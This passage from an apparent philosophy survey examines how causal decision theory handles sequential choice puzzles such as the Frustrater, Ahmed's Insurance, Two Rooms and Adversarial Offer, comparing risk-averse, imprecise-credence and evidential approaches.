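The faults also give her different grounds for complaint. If an option is dominated, she can name another that would certainly have paid more. If it is never best, she knows that some other option has a higher U, but which one depends on her credences. If it isn't ratifiable, she knows only that she would prefer another option once she had settled on it, which may be a poor reason to avoid it. Spencer and Wells illustrate this with Skyrms's Three Shells, in which a reliable predictor forecasts which shell the agent will choose. If he forecast J, then J holds $1 and K and L are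 empty. If he forecast K, then J is empty, K holds $9 and L holds $10. J is ratifiable and K isn't, since an agent sure of choosing K would rather have L. But people who choose K usually get $9, while people who choose J usually get $1.

### Versions of CDT that can choose the envelope

The proof that the envelope is never best assumes that the agent has a single credence for each state and ranks options by their average payoff. Some causal decision theorists might give up one of these assumptions but keep the causal part of the theory.

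Solomon suggests risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts with an option's worst possible payoff and adds each increase to the next higher payoff, multiplied by r(x). Here x is the probability of getting at least that higher payoff, and r is now a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent might have r(x) = x², which gives less weight to gains she isn't sure of.

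Suppose her credences are 0.25 that the Frustrater forecast A, 0.25 that he forecast B and 0.5 that he forecast the envelope. Box A then pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25. Box B has the same value, so she prefers the envelope, which is worth $40. Ordinary CDT would value each box at $50. She also prefers the envelope to tossing a coin between the boxes. The toss averages $50 whatever he forecast, but given her credences and risk aversion, it is worth the same $31.25 as a box.

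This agent doesn't always take the envelope. If she is nearly sure that the Frustrater predicted she would take it, she is nearly sure that each box holds $50, and she takes a box. So the envelope isn't ratifiable for her if the Frustrater is 90% reliable. Solomon calculates that if she keeps revising her credences as she deliberates, she ends up indifferent between the three options but about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. He doesn't say whether risk aversion of this kind is rational. If it isn't, he argues, causal decision theorists can dismiss the envelope's appeal as another instance of a familiar mistake.

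Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest imprecise credences. The evidence may not justify any exact credence about which box is full, in which case a set of credence functions can represent the agent. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for such agents, and the rules differ on whether the agent may choose the envelope. E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set, so it rules the envelope out. Maximality rules an option out only if some other single option has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

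If we ignore the possibility that each box holds $50, and the agent's credence that the money is in A ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each box is worth only $10 under its least favourable credence function. Γ-maximin then selects the envelope, and maximality permits it. If her credence ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55, each box is worth at least $45, and both rules rule out the envelope. Γ-maximin selects the envelope once the range extends below 0.4 and above 0.6. But if she can choose a box by tossing a coin, and the Frustrater can't foresee the outcome and doesn't punish the toss, Γ-maximin selects the toss, which is worth $50 under every function.

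Boxes A and B are roughly complementary bets, since one wins when the other loses. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent always accepts at least one of two such bets. An agent with precise credences does accept at least one, which is why the Frustrater's boxes attract her. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Bradley's argument that an agent with imprecise credences should sometimes refuse both.

Neither risk aversion nor Γ-maximin ranks a strictly dominated plan first. If Q pays at least $0.50 more than P in every state, its risk-weighted value is at least $0.50 higher, and so is its lowest expected utility over the set of probability functions. In Psycho Insurance, risk aversion and Γ-maximin affect only the choice between the two undominated plans. An agent with r(x) = x² values pressing and declining the insurance at −1 + 2(1 − p)², so she prefers it to neither pressing nor buying insurance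 only if p is below about 0.29. For a risk-neutral agent, the threshold is 0.5.

Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, argue that it is hard to find a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and also recommends taking the envelope. One of their cases doubles the money in the boxes to $200 but keeps the envelope at $40. They think the envelope is as attractive as before, because the predictor is just as likely to frustrate the agent. But with r(x) = x², at least one box is now worth $50 or more whatever her credences, so Solomon's agent always takes a box. She would choose the envelope only if she were more risk-averse.

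In another of their cases, the agent can also pay $20 for the envelope, and a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if he forecast that she would pay. Neither CDT, EDT nor any theory that ranks options by a weighted average of U and V then recommends taking the envelope without paying. Borchert and Spencer think this choice is rational if two-boxing and taking the original envelope are. Γ-maximin can recommend it, because if the agent's set includes every possible credence function, the lowest values are $0 for each box, $20 for paying and $40 for taking the envelope without paying.

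Spencer and Wells describe a further case, The Semi-Frustrater, that neither change to CDT can accommodate. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives whatever is in the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in one box, trying to pick the one she won't choose. Using her right hand earns her an extra $5, but he is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Right-handers therefore average $15 and left-handers $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, even though pressing the same button with her right hand would pay $5 more in every state. They distinguish the case from Newcomb's problem because left-handers and right-handers choose in rooms that contain the same amount of money, whereas one-boxers usually find a million dollars waiting and two-boxers don't. A causal decision theorist who accepts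 their verdict has to give up the dominance principle, since risk-averse CDT and Γ-maximin both rank the right-handed press of each button $5 above the left-handed one.

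## How can step-by-step choice end in a dominated plan?

A planning choice never ends in a dominated plan, but an agent who chooses one act at a time never faces a planning choice. Spencer examines such an agent in a variant of Newcomb Insurance that he calls Ahmed's Insurance. The transparent box again holds $10, but the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and a $50 debt if he forecast two-boxing. As before, the bet "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and the bet "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

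| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds the debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Every payoff is $50 lower than in the earlier version with $10 in the transparent box, so taking one box and betting "wrong" still dominates taking both and betting "right". Taking both and betting "wrong" also dominates taking one and betting "right", by $60 in each column.

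Subtracting $50 from every payoff gives the agent no reason to choose differently, but it turns a certain gain of $35 into a certain loss of $15.

### Working back from the bet

Backward induction starts with the second choice. Suppose that the predictor is 90% reliable whichever act she chooses. If she has taken one box, she is 90% confident that it holds $50. Betting "right" then has an expected total of 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55, while betting "wrong" gives her $25 for certain. If she has taken both boxes, she is 90% confident of the debt. Betting "right" then leaves her with −$15, while betting "wrong" has an expected total of 0.1 × $135 − 0.9 × $65 = −$45.

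She therefore bets "right" whatever she did first, and would do so as long as she thought the predictor was more than 75% reliable. CDT and EDT both recommend this bet, and Spencer says that any sane decision theory would too.

At the first stage she can foresee the bet, so she is really choosing between the two plans that include it. Let d be her credence that the opaque box holds the debt. Then

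U(one box) = 75(1 − d) − 125d = 75 − 200d

U(both boxes) = −15.

If d is 0.5, taking one box is worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15. She takes both, bets "right" and loses $15 for certain, although taking one box and making the other bet would have guaranteed her a $25 gain.

The two values are equal when d is 0.45, so the sure loss arises only if d is higher. If d is lower, she takes one box and bets "right". This usually pays her $75 and averages $55 with a 90% reliable predictor, but taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $60 more whatever the predictor forecast. She carries out a dominated plan in either case, and her credence about the box affects only which dominated plan it is.

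That credence, d, depends on what she expects to do. If q is her credence that she will take one box, then d = 0.9 − 0.8q, so d is 0.5 when q is 0.5. Her choices lead to the sure loss if she is less than about 56% confident that she will take one box. Becoming more confident that she will take both boxes doesn't make her prefer one box. Even if she is certain that she will take both, d is 0.9, and one box is worth −$105 to her while both boxes are worth −$15.

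Foresight doesn't cause the problem either. An agent who ignored the coming bet would take both boxes, because that pays $10 more whatever is in the opaque one, and she would then bet "right" and lose $15. Both dominated plans include that bet and the other two don't, so anyone who makes it has carried out a dominated plan, however she chose her first act.

### The same case as a planning choice

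Now suppose that she could choose both acts at once. The bet "right" drops out, because the plans that include it can't rank first. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $25, and taking both and betting "wrong" is worth 135 − 200d. These are equal when d is 0.55. Setting the two methods side by side gives:

| Credence in the debt (d) | Planning choice | Stepwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Both boxes, bet "wrong" | One box, bet "right" |
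| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | Both boxes, bet "wrong" | Both boxes, bet "right" |
| Above 0.55 | One box, bet "wrong" | Both boxes, bet "right" |

As their confidence in the debt grows, the planner switches from taking two boxes to taking one, while the stepwise chooser switches from one to two. They differ because the bet determines which first act is the gamble. For someone who will bet "wrong", taking both boxes gains $135 or loses $65, and taking one is safe. For someone who will bet "right", taking one box gains $75 or loses $125, and taking both is safe, though it guarantees a loss.

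In the top and bottom rows, the methods disagree about both acts, and the top-ranked plan dominates the one she carries out. In the middle row, they agree about the first act. At d = 0.5, the best plan is to take both boxes and bet "wrong", which is worth $35. She takes both boxes, as that plan requires, but then makes the other bet.

### Two credences about one box

The two methods use the same payoffs but different credences. When she assesses her first act a, she expects to follow it with some bet b(a), and CDT has her choose a to maximise

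Σ C(k) · u(a, b(a), k).

The credences here are unconditional, and they are the same for both first acts. When she comes to the bet, she has already done a, and she chooses b to maximise

Σ C(k | a) · u(a, b, k).

At the first stage, with d at 0.5, she thinks anyone who takes both boxes should bet "wrong", because this is worth $50 more than betting "right". Once she has taken both boxes, her credence in the debt is 0.9, and betting "right" is worth $30 more.

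She learns nothing unexpected between her two choices. She knew from the start that if she took both boxes, she would be 90% confident of the debt. But under CDT, she can't use that conditional credence to assess taking both boxes, because her act would only indicate the debt, not cause it. Once she has acted, her act is a fact about the past, so she can treat it as evidence about what is in the box, and that evidence determines her second choice.

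If her first act gave her no evidence about the state, C(k | a) would equal C(k), and the two methods would agree. She would use the same credences to pick the best bet after each first act and then to pick the first act whose best continuation had the highest value. No plan could then have a higher U than the one she carried out, so no plan could dominate it. For example, if the predictor is right only half the time, d stays at 0.5 whatever she does. Betting "wrong" is then better after either act, so she takes both boxes and bets "wrong", which is an undominated plan.

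If the correlation is weak, with a predictor that is more than 50% but less than 75% reliable, her first act changes her credences, but not enough for her to bet "right". She therefore still ends with one of the two undominated plans.

EDT uses the conditional credences at both stages. With a 90% reliable predictor, it assigns the four plans values of $55, $25, −$15 and −$45, in the order of the payoff table. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box and bets "right". This plan is dominated, and she follows it whether she chooses a whole plan or one act at a time.

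A follower of CDT should expect some mismatch. Discussing the version with a coin, Schwarz points out that a plan may have the highest causal expected utility only while the agent believes she won't carry it out. Here, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" ranks first only if d is below 0.55, which requires her to be at least 44% confident of taking one box. Once she has taken both, the plan is worth −$45 to her. Schwarz concludes that causal decision theorists should reject the principle that each act in the best plan must still be best once the agent has performed the earlier ones.

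### What would she bet after the other act?

Backward induction requires predicting what the agent would do after each first act, including the one she doesn't choose. The calculation above assumed that she would be confident in the predictor either way. Schwarz questions this assumption in his discussion of Psycho Insurance.

Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer thinks that the opaque box is empty, and that she would have got nothing if she had taken it alone. When she imagines taking it alone, she could imagine either expecting a million dollars and being shocked to find nothing, or knowingly taking an empty box. Schwarz finds the second reading defensible, though not obviously correct. On this reading, the two-boxer supposes that the predictor would have made a mistake and that she would have believed he had.

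This would make a difference in Ahmed's Insurance. Suppose the agent is almost sure she will take both boxes, and so about 90% confident of the debt. If she would keep that belief after taking one box, she would then bet "wrong", for a guaranteed $25. This is better than losing $15, so she now has a reason to take one box.

But the same reasoning also gives her a reason to take both boxes if she is almost sure she will take only one. She is then about 90% confident of the $50, and she expects $55 from betting "right". If she would keep that belief on taking both boxes, she would bet "wrong" in that case too, and her expected total would be 0.9 × $135 − 0.1 × $65 = $115.

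On this way of thinking, it is hard to say what she should do first, but she still ends up with a dominated plan. Once she has actually taken one box or both, she will be confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she will bet "right".

### A game between the earlier and the later self

Causal decision theorists usually say that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor gives them worse opportunities. This explains part of the result in Ahmed's Insurance. People who follow EDT average $55, partly because their opaque box usually holds $50, while people who take both boxes usually find the debt. But it can't explain why an agent ends up with −$15, because she could have had $25 whatever was in the box. Gallow concedes that the usual explanation also fails for Utility Cycle, his own case, in which agents pay to swap boxes.

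Another defence is that each of her choices was rational even though together they cost her money. Spencer accepts this defence, although he rejects CDT for other reasons. Following an idea of Ahmed's, he treats her selves at the first and second stages as two players in a game. The first number in each cell below is the plan's value to the earlier self, whose credences about the box are even. The second is its value to the later self, who has taken account of the first act.

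| | Bet "right" | Bet "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier self chooses the row and the later self chooses the column. Taking both boxes is $10 better for the earlier self whichever bet follows (−15 rather than −25, or 35 rather than 25). Betting "right" is better for the later self in either row (55 rather than 25, or −15 rather than −45). If each does what is better for her, they end in the bottom left cell with −15 each, though both would prefer the top right cell, where each has 25.

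This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Here, the earlier self's equivalent of staying silent is taking one box, and the later self's is betting "wrong". Most causal decision theorists think that a suspect who can't influence the other should confess, and that neither suspect is irrational just because the pair do badly. Spencer thinks the same is true of the two selves. He concludes that an agent can be perfectly rational and still take a sequence of acts that guarantees her less than another available sequence would have.

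The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when d is between 0.45 and 0.55, because only then is taking both boxes better for the earlier self whichever way the later self bets. If the later self will bet "right", taking both is better when d is above 0.45, and if she will bet "wrong", it is better when d is below 0.55. Above 0.55, the earlier self would take one box if she could count on the later self to bet "wrong", but she can't, so she takes both.

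Spencer notes that whenever d is above 0.45, the sure loss is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing her own choice. His defence of the sure loss therefore requires only that each self chooses well given what the other does, not that the game is an exact prisoner's dilemma.

Below 0.45, the only equilibrium is taking one box and betting "right". This plan is also dominated, since taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $60 more whatever is in the box. The earlier self would prefer that alternative, but the later self would not, because she values it at −$45 and the plan they carry out at $55.

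This is possible because the later self's numbers are based on different credences in each row. In the top row she is 90% confident of the $50, and in the bottom row she is 90% confident of the debt. Her four numbers are the evidential values of the plans, so the conflict in the game is between CDT's ranking of the plans and EDT's. She never has to choose between rows, and within a row CDT and EDT agree. The sure loss looks tragic when the −15 in one row is compared with the 25 in the other. That comparison doesn't depend on her credences, because each of those plans pays the same whatever is in the box.

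### A tragedy of the commons with one herder

Gallow defends causal decision theorists in a similar way. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by putting one more animal on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Gallow compares the stages of a person's life to the herders, since an agent who can't bind her later selves is like a group of agents who can't coordinate. If a series of rational choices predictably ruins her, he calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", and he doesn't think it shows that any of the choices was irrational.

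He also replies that evidentialists, too, do predictably worse than causalists in some sequences of choices, though he finds this reply less convincing. Weatherson (2024) presents one such sequence in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* In *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus uses an example of Skyrms's to argue that evidentialists are hardly better placed than causalists to be dynamically consistent, that is, to keep to a plan. A 2024 article with the same title extends the point to every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates, given the assumptions about belief behind the charge of inconsistency. These results make it harder to use such cases in favour of EDT, but they don't show that the choices in Ahmed's Insurance are rational, which is what the comparison with the commons is meant to show.

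Herders with the power to make binding agreements could all gain by agreeing to limit their animals, but the two selves would use that power differently. At even credences, an earlier self who could dictate the later bet would take both boxes and impose the bet "wrong" rather than choose the plan that gives each self $25. She values this plan at $35, while the later self values it at −$45. If the predictor is 90% reliable about people who do this, they lose $45 on average, three times the sure loss. She would impose the plan that both selves prefer to the sure loss only if d is above 0.55.

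Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, raises a more basic objection. He agrees with Gallow that bad results in sequential choice don't necessarily show that the individual choices were irrational. But he argues that a tragedy of the commons can never arise among utilitarians who care only about the total good of their community. Such a herder wouldn't add an animal that harmed the others more than it benefited her. An agent in a sequential problem is in the same position, because at every stage she cares only about her total payoff. Schwarz makes the objection about Utility Cycle, which he thinks is closer to Newcomb's problem, but it applies just as well to Ahmed's Insurance, where both selves want the same person to have as much money as possible.

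Spencer's table seems to conflict with this. Whatever is in the box, the two selves would receive the same amount of money in each cell, but their numbers differ in two of the cells. For one box and the bet "right", the earlier self has −25 and the later self has 55. Both know that this plan pays $75 or loses $125. They disagree only about the probability of the debt, which the earlier self puts at 0.5 and the later self, after taking one box, puts at 0.1.

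Differences in credence are enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma between people with a single aim. Suppose that two trustees, Anna and Ben, manage a charity's money and care about nothing else. They visit the ticket counters from the first example, where a $6 ticket pays $10 if the coin under the cup landed the right way. Anna is 90% confident of heads and Ben is 90% confident of tails. Each may buy one ticket with the charity's money, Anna on heads and Ben on tails. The table gives the expected result for the charity, first by Anna's credences and then by Ben's:

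| | Ben buys tails | Ben doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna buys heads | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| Anna doesn't buy | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each of the two utilitarians expects that buying a ticket will gain the charity $3, whatever the other does. So both buy, and the charity loses $2 for certain. Schwarz's principle so holds only for utilitarians who also agree about the facts. In Ahmed's Insurance, the two selves have different credences, so their shared aim doesn't rule out a tragedy.

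Schwarz could reply that the trustees can easily fix this problem. If their credences differ because each has evidence that the other lacks, they should share it. Once they settled on a single credence, at most one of the tickets would look worth buying, and the charity would no longer face a certain loss.

The two selves can't settle their difference like that, because neither is withholding information from the other. The later self remembers everything the earlier one knew, and the earlier self already knows how confident she will be of the debt after each act. If she assessed each act by those later credences, one box would be worth $55 and both boxes −$15, so she would take one box. But EDT assesses acts this way, and a causal decision theorist refuses to for the same reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, namely that the act is only a sign of what is already in the box.

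So whether the comparison with the tragedy of the commons succeeds depends on that earlier dispute. Someone who accepts the causalist's reason can hold that the earlier self was right to ignore what her act would indicate, that the later self was right to take it into account, and that they lost $15 because their credences differed. Someone who rejects that reason will say that the earlier self made a mistake when she took both boxes, and that this explains the loss without the comparison.

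## Why would a causal decision theorist pay to avoid a choice she could decline?

Spencer excuses the agent who takes a sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance, but he thinks another two-stage problem refutes CDT. In Two Rooms, an agent must enter one of two rooms. Room 1 gives her $35. In Room 2 she faces The Frustrater and may take box A, box B or the envelope containing $40. Yesterday he predicted what she would take if she entered Room 2. She knows all this, so she knows she could enter Room 2 and leave with $40. But if she also knows she follows CDT, she takes the $35.

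### What the second room is worth

She starts with the later choice. Whatever her credences are, at least one box has a higher U than the envelope, so she is certain that she would take a box in Room 2. What she would get depends on how often she would pick the box with the money in it. The value of entering is therefore

U(Room 2) = C(A full) · a · 100 + C(B full) · b · 100 + C(split) · 50.

Here a is her credence that she would take A if A held the $100, b is the corresponding credence for B, and "split" means that each box holds $50. If she thinks the Frustrater is almost infallible, a and b are close to zero, because he fills A only when he expects her to take B, and vice versa. A split is also very unlikely, because he splits the money only when he expects her to take the envelope. Room 2 is then worth about $0 to her.

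Spencer also gives an example with a weaker predictor. Her credence is 0.4 that A is full, 0.4 that B is full and 0.2 that the money is split. If one box is full, she has a 20% chance of taking it. Room 2 is worth $8 + $8 + $10 = $26, still less than the $35 from Room 1. If the Frustrater is right with probability r and divides his errors evenly, Room 2 is worth $75(1 − r), so she prefers Room 1 if he is right more than about 53% of the time.

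Once inside Room 2, though, she would value each box at $50 if she thought them equally likely to be full. As Solomon explains, present and future acts are assessed differently under CDT. She ignores what a present option would indicate about the world, but she treats a future act like any other event, which may be a sign of how things already are. Before she enters, she therefore treats taking A later as a sign that A is empty, but she disregards that sign when she is choosing between the boxes.

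In Ahmed's Insurance, where nobody has forecast the bet, planning and stepwise choice disagree because the first act is evidence about the opaque box. In Two Rooms, they disagree because the Frustrater has forecast the second choice, even though entering a room is no evidence about that forecast.

### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer's argument against choosing Room 1 relies on the Guaranteed Principle, according to which a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. A decision "guarantees" an amount if there is an option that the agent knows would pay that amount. It "forces" an amount if she knows that every option would pay it. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so a rational agent prefers Room 2.

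The motivation for the principle is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. If there were a third room containing only the envelope, the agent would rather enter it than Room 1, because $40 is more than $35. Room 2 contains the same envelope plus the boxes, which she is free to ignore, so it should be at least as good as the third room. She should therefore prefer Room 2 to Room 1.

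The principle applies only to perfectly rational agents who expect to remain so. Spencer imagines having a lesion that would make him pick one of the worst options whenever he faced a decision of the guaranteeing kind. He should then prefer the decision that forces the smaller amount, to protect himself from his disposition. He thinks the follower of CDT is in a similar position. She would almost certainly take an empty box in Room 2, so she is right to avoid that room. In his view, her mistake is being disposed to take a box at all, and a rational agent has no such disposition to guard against.

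A causal decision theorist could reply that extra options are harmless only to someone who will choose well among them, and that she does choose well when she takes a box. But then she has to say that she would choose perfectly rationally in Room 2 and would still pay $5 to avoid the choice. She also can't easily reject the principle itself, which Spencer compares to the causal dominance reasoning behind two-boxing. He expects any objection to the principle to come from one-boxers.

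The agent in Two Rooms ends up with less than another sequence of choices would have ensured, which Spencer calls diachronic exploitation. He doesn't count this against CDT, because the same thing happens in Ahmed's Insurance, where he finds both choices rational. The Guaranteed Principle doesn't rule out those choices either, because although taking one box leads to a bet that guarantees $25, taking both boxes doesn't force a loss of $15. The agent could still bet "wrong" and either win $135 or lose $65.

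Nor can a causal decision theorist explain the preference for Room 1 as the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma between earlier and later selves. Suppose the agent thinks the two boxes equally likely to hold the $100. Spencer calculates what each plan is worth to each of the two selves:

| Plan | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Room 1 | $35 | $35 |
| Enter Room 2 and take either box | $50 | $50 |
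| Enter Room 2 and take the envelope | $40 | $40 |

The selves agree about every plan, and both prefer every plan that starts in Room 2 to every plan that starts in Room 1. So a conflict of interest between them can't explain why the agent enters Room 1. She enters it because she expects to take whichever box is empty, and the values in the table leave out that correlation between her choice and the boxes' contents.

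Some versions of CDT calculate U by "imaging". To suppose that she enters Room 2, the agent shifts her credence in each world where she doesn't enter it to the closest worlds where she does. An editor suggested to Spencer that the agent might divide the shifted credence equally between taking A and taking B, regardless of where the money is. She would then get $50 on average in the worlds that receive the shifted credence, but still about $0 in the worlds where she was going to enter anyway. If she were 30% confident of entering, Room 2 would be worth 0.7 × $50 = $35, and she would be indifferent between the rooms. This still violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires her to prefer Room 2.

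Solomon offers a different defence, in which a risk-averse agent may take the envelope. If she expects to take it, Room 2 is worth $40 to her and she enters. But on his own account of her deliberation, she is only about 85% confident that she will take it. If she takes a box instead, the 90% reliable Frustrater has probably left it empty. If she weights a chance of x by x², as in Solomon's example, Room 2 is then worth only about $30 to her, so she would still choose Room 1. The defence works for an agent who is sure she will take the envelope, but such an agent would expect $50 in each box and prefer a box. Solomon acknowledges that risk-neutral causal decision theorists can't use the defence.

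### A seller who profits from the prediction

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case, Adversarial Offer, that is similar to Two Rooms except that somebody gains from the agent's choice. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer is risk-neutral, and the seller can predict the result of any randomising device he has.

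Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted he would buy B1, B2 or nothing. B1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For B2 it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. For that box,

U(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Buying nothing is worth $0, so under CDT he should buy a box. But whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller's prediction was wrong, which has probability 0.25. His actual expected return is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the seller's expected profit is $0.25. Once he has paid, he agrees with her that he loses money on average, because he can then treat his purchase as evidence that the box is empty.

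Oesterheld and Conitzer think Adversarial Offer is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem, in which a two-boxer gets less than a one-boxer but doesn't hand over money she could have kept. A causal decision theorist who expected the opaque box to be empty wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to face Newcomb's problem. In Adversarial Offer she could walk away and lose nothing, yet she buys. Anyone who can predict such buyers has an incentive to make them the offer.

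### Paying twenty cents to stay away

The buyer loses money only on average, since a quarter of the time he makes $2. To turn this into a sure loss, the seller could charge a small fee to cancel the purchase, but a buyer who foresaw that he would cancel might not buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

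If he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. As in Two Rooms, he treats the later purchase as an event to predict, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid it. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. This is their reply to the objection that the offer seems unfair because the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

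The prediction is already settled on Monday, so it provides legitimate columns for a table of plans. Each plan that involves Tuesday's sale starts with refusing to pay on Monday:

| Plan | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying nothing dominates opting out, so CDT can't rank opting out first in a planning choice. But buying nothing is never best either, since one of the boxes always has a U of at least $0.50. A buyer who chose a whole plan on Monday would therefore refuse to pay to opt out and would plan to buy a box.

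Two Rooms has the same structure. Entering Room 2 and taking the envelope pays $5 more than Room 1 whatever the Frustrater forecast, so it dominates Room 1. But taking the envelope is never best, so an agent who chose a whole plan would enter Room 2 and take a box. Spencer agrees that she would choose Room 2 if plans were real options, and that this would remove the conflict with the Guaranteed Principle. With a Frustrater who is 90% reliable and divides his errors evenly, the average results are:

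| How the agent chooses | Two Rooms | Adversarial Offer with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, one act at a time | Room 1: $35 | Opt out: −$0.20 |
| CDT, choosing a whole plan | Room 2, take a box: $7.50 | Buy a box: −$0.25 |
| EDT | Room 2, take the envelope: $40 | Buy nothing: $0 |

In both cases, people who use CDT to choose a whole plan avoid the dominated plan but do worse on average than people who carry it out. The stepwise chooser pays a small amount to avoid a choice she expects to go badly, while the planner makes that choice. The loss comes from the choice of a box, and comparing plans doesn't change what CDT recommends for that choice.

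A causal decision theorist might reply that agents often see a decision differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, she would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change of mind because the examination ends her influence over the contents of the opaque box. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no influence over the boxes on either Monday or Tuesday, and no similar change occurs between the two days.

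### Can the seller predict the buyer?

These losses can't arise if no one can predict a causal decision theorist's choices, but the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box would still have a U of $0.05 or more for the buyer, but the one he bought would be worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average, less than the dollar he paid. For any accuracy above 50%, the seller can find an amount that leads him to buy and lose money on average. A causal decision theorist could insist that a person with predictable habits isn't following CDT, but then following the theory would require being completely unpredictable.

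That requirement is hardest to accept when the buyer is a deterministic computer program. A seller who knows the source code can run the program and see which box it buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer say the reply would then imply that no such program can follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory. They add that someone could in principle predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically by making an exact copy of it.

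Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show that in their simplified offer, no program can both know every logical fact, including what its own code will do, and always choose the better option. The program can take a certain payoff of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the program takes the certain payoff on this very problem and 0 otherwise. If it knows that it will take the certain payoff, the other option pays 1, so it takes that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option pays 0, so it takes the certain payoff. Either way it does something it knew it wouldn't do, which is a contradiction. But a program can follow CDT without knowing its own output in advance. It only needs credences about the boxes, and it buys the one that looks better.

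The same work describes how a program that faces the offer repeatedly could learn to avoid the loss. The program considers simple rules, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff. If a rule promises more than the program expects to get, the program may keep rejecting it only if the rule has fallen far enough short of its promises when tested. The rule "take the certain 1/2" always delivers what it promises, so the program must eventually expect at least 1/2 in nearly every round. In the long run, its expectations also mustn't exceed its actual average payoff. The other option pays 0 whenever the program takes it, so the program must come to take the certain payoff almost every time. This isn't a defence of CDT, because the program ignores what the options it didn't take would have paid, and it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

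### Can the buyer randomise?

Tossing a coin would solve the buyer's problem if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. The buyer would find $3 at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average, so he would have no reason to pay on Monday. Tossing a coin in Room 2 would likewise be worth $50.

But CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the better of the two boxes. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically instead of tossing a coin still follows CDT, and the seller can still profit from him. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the boxes may not be tied, for example if B1 always contains an extra cent.

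Even a buyer who always randomises when he is indifferent isn't safe. Like the Frustrater, the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him toss a coin, and CDT would then tell him to pick a box without tossing one. If she instead left both boxes empty whenever she predicted that he would randomise, he might refuse to buy, but she could then promise $5 instead of $3. If he is 50% confident that both are empty, one of them still has at least a 25% chance of containing money, so it would be worth at least $1.25 to him. She would still profit if the box he bought was full less than 20% of the time.

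Neal argues that forbidding an agent to randomise may amount to forbidding her to use CDT. His example is an agent in Newcomb Insurance who is choosing between the two undominated plans. A screen shows her current choice, and she can press a button to change it. Whatever the screen shows when time runs out becomes final, but she can't tell exactly when that will be. Each time she leans towards one choice, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it, so the other starts to look better and she presses the button. With $10 in the transparent box and a 90% reliable predictor, the screen would show one-boxing about 44% of the time.

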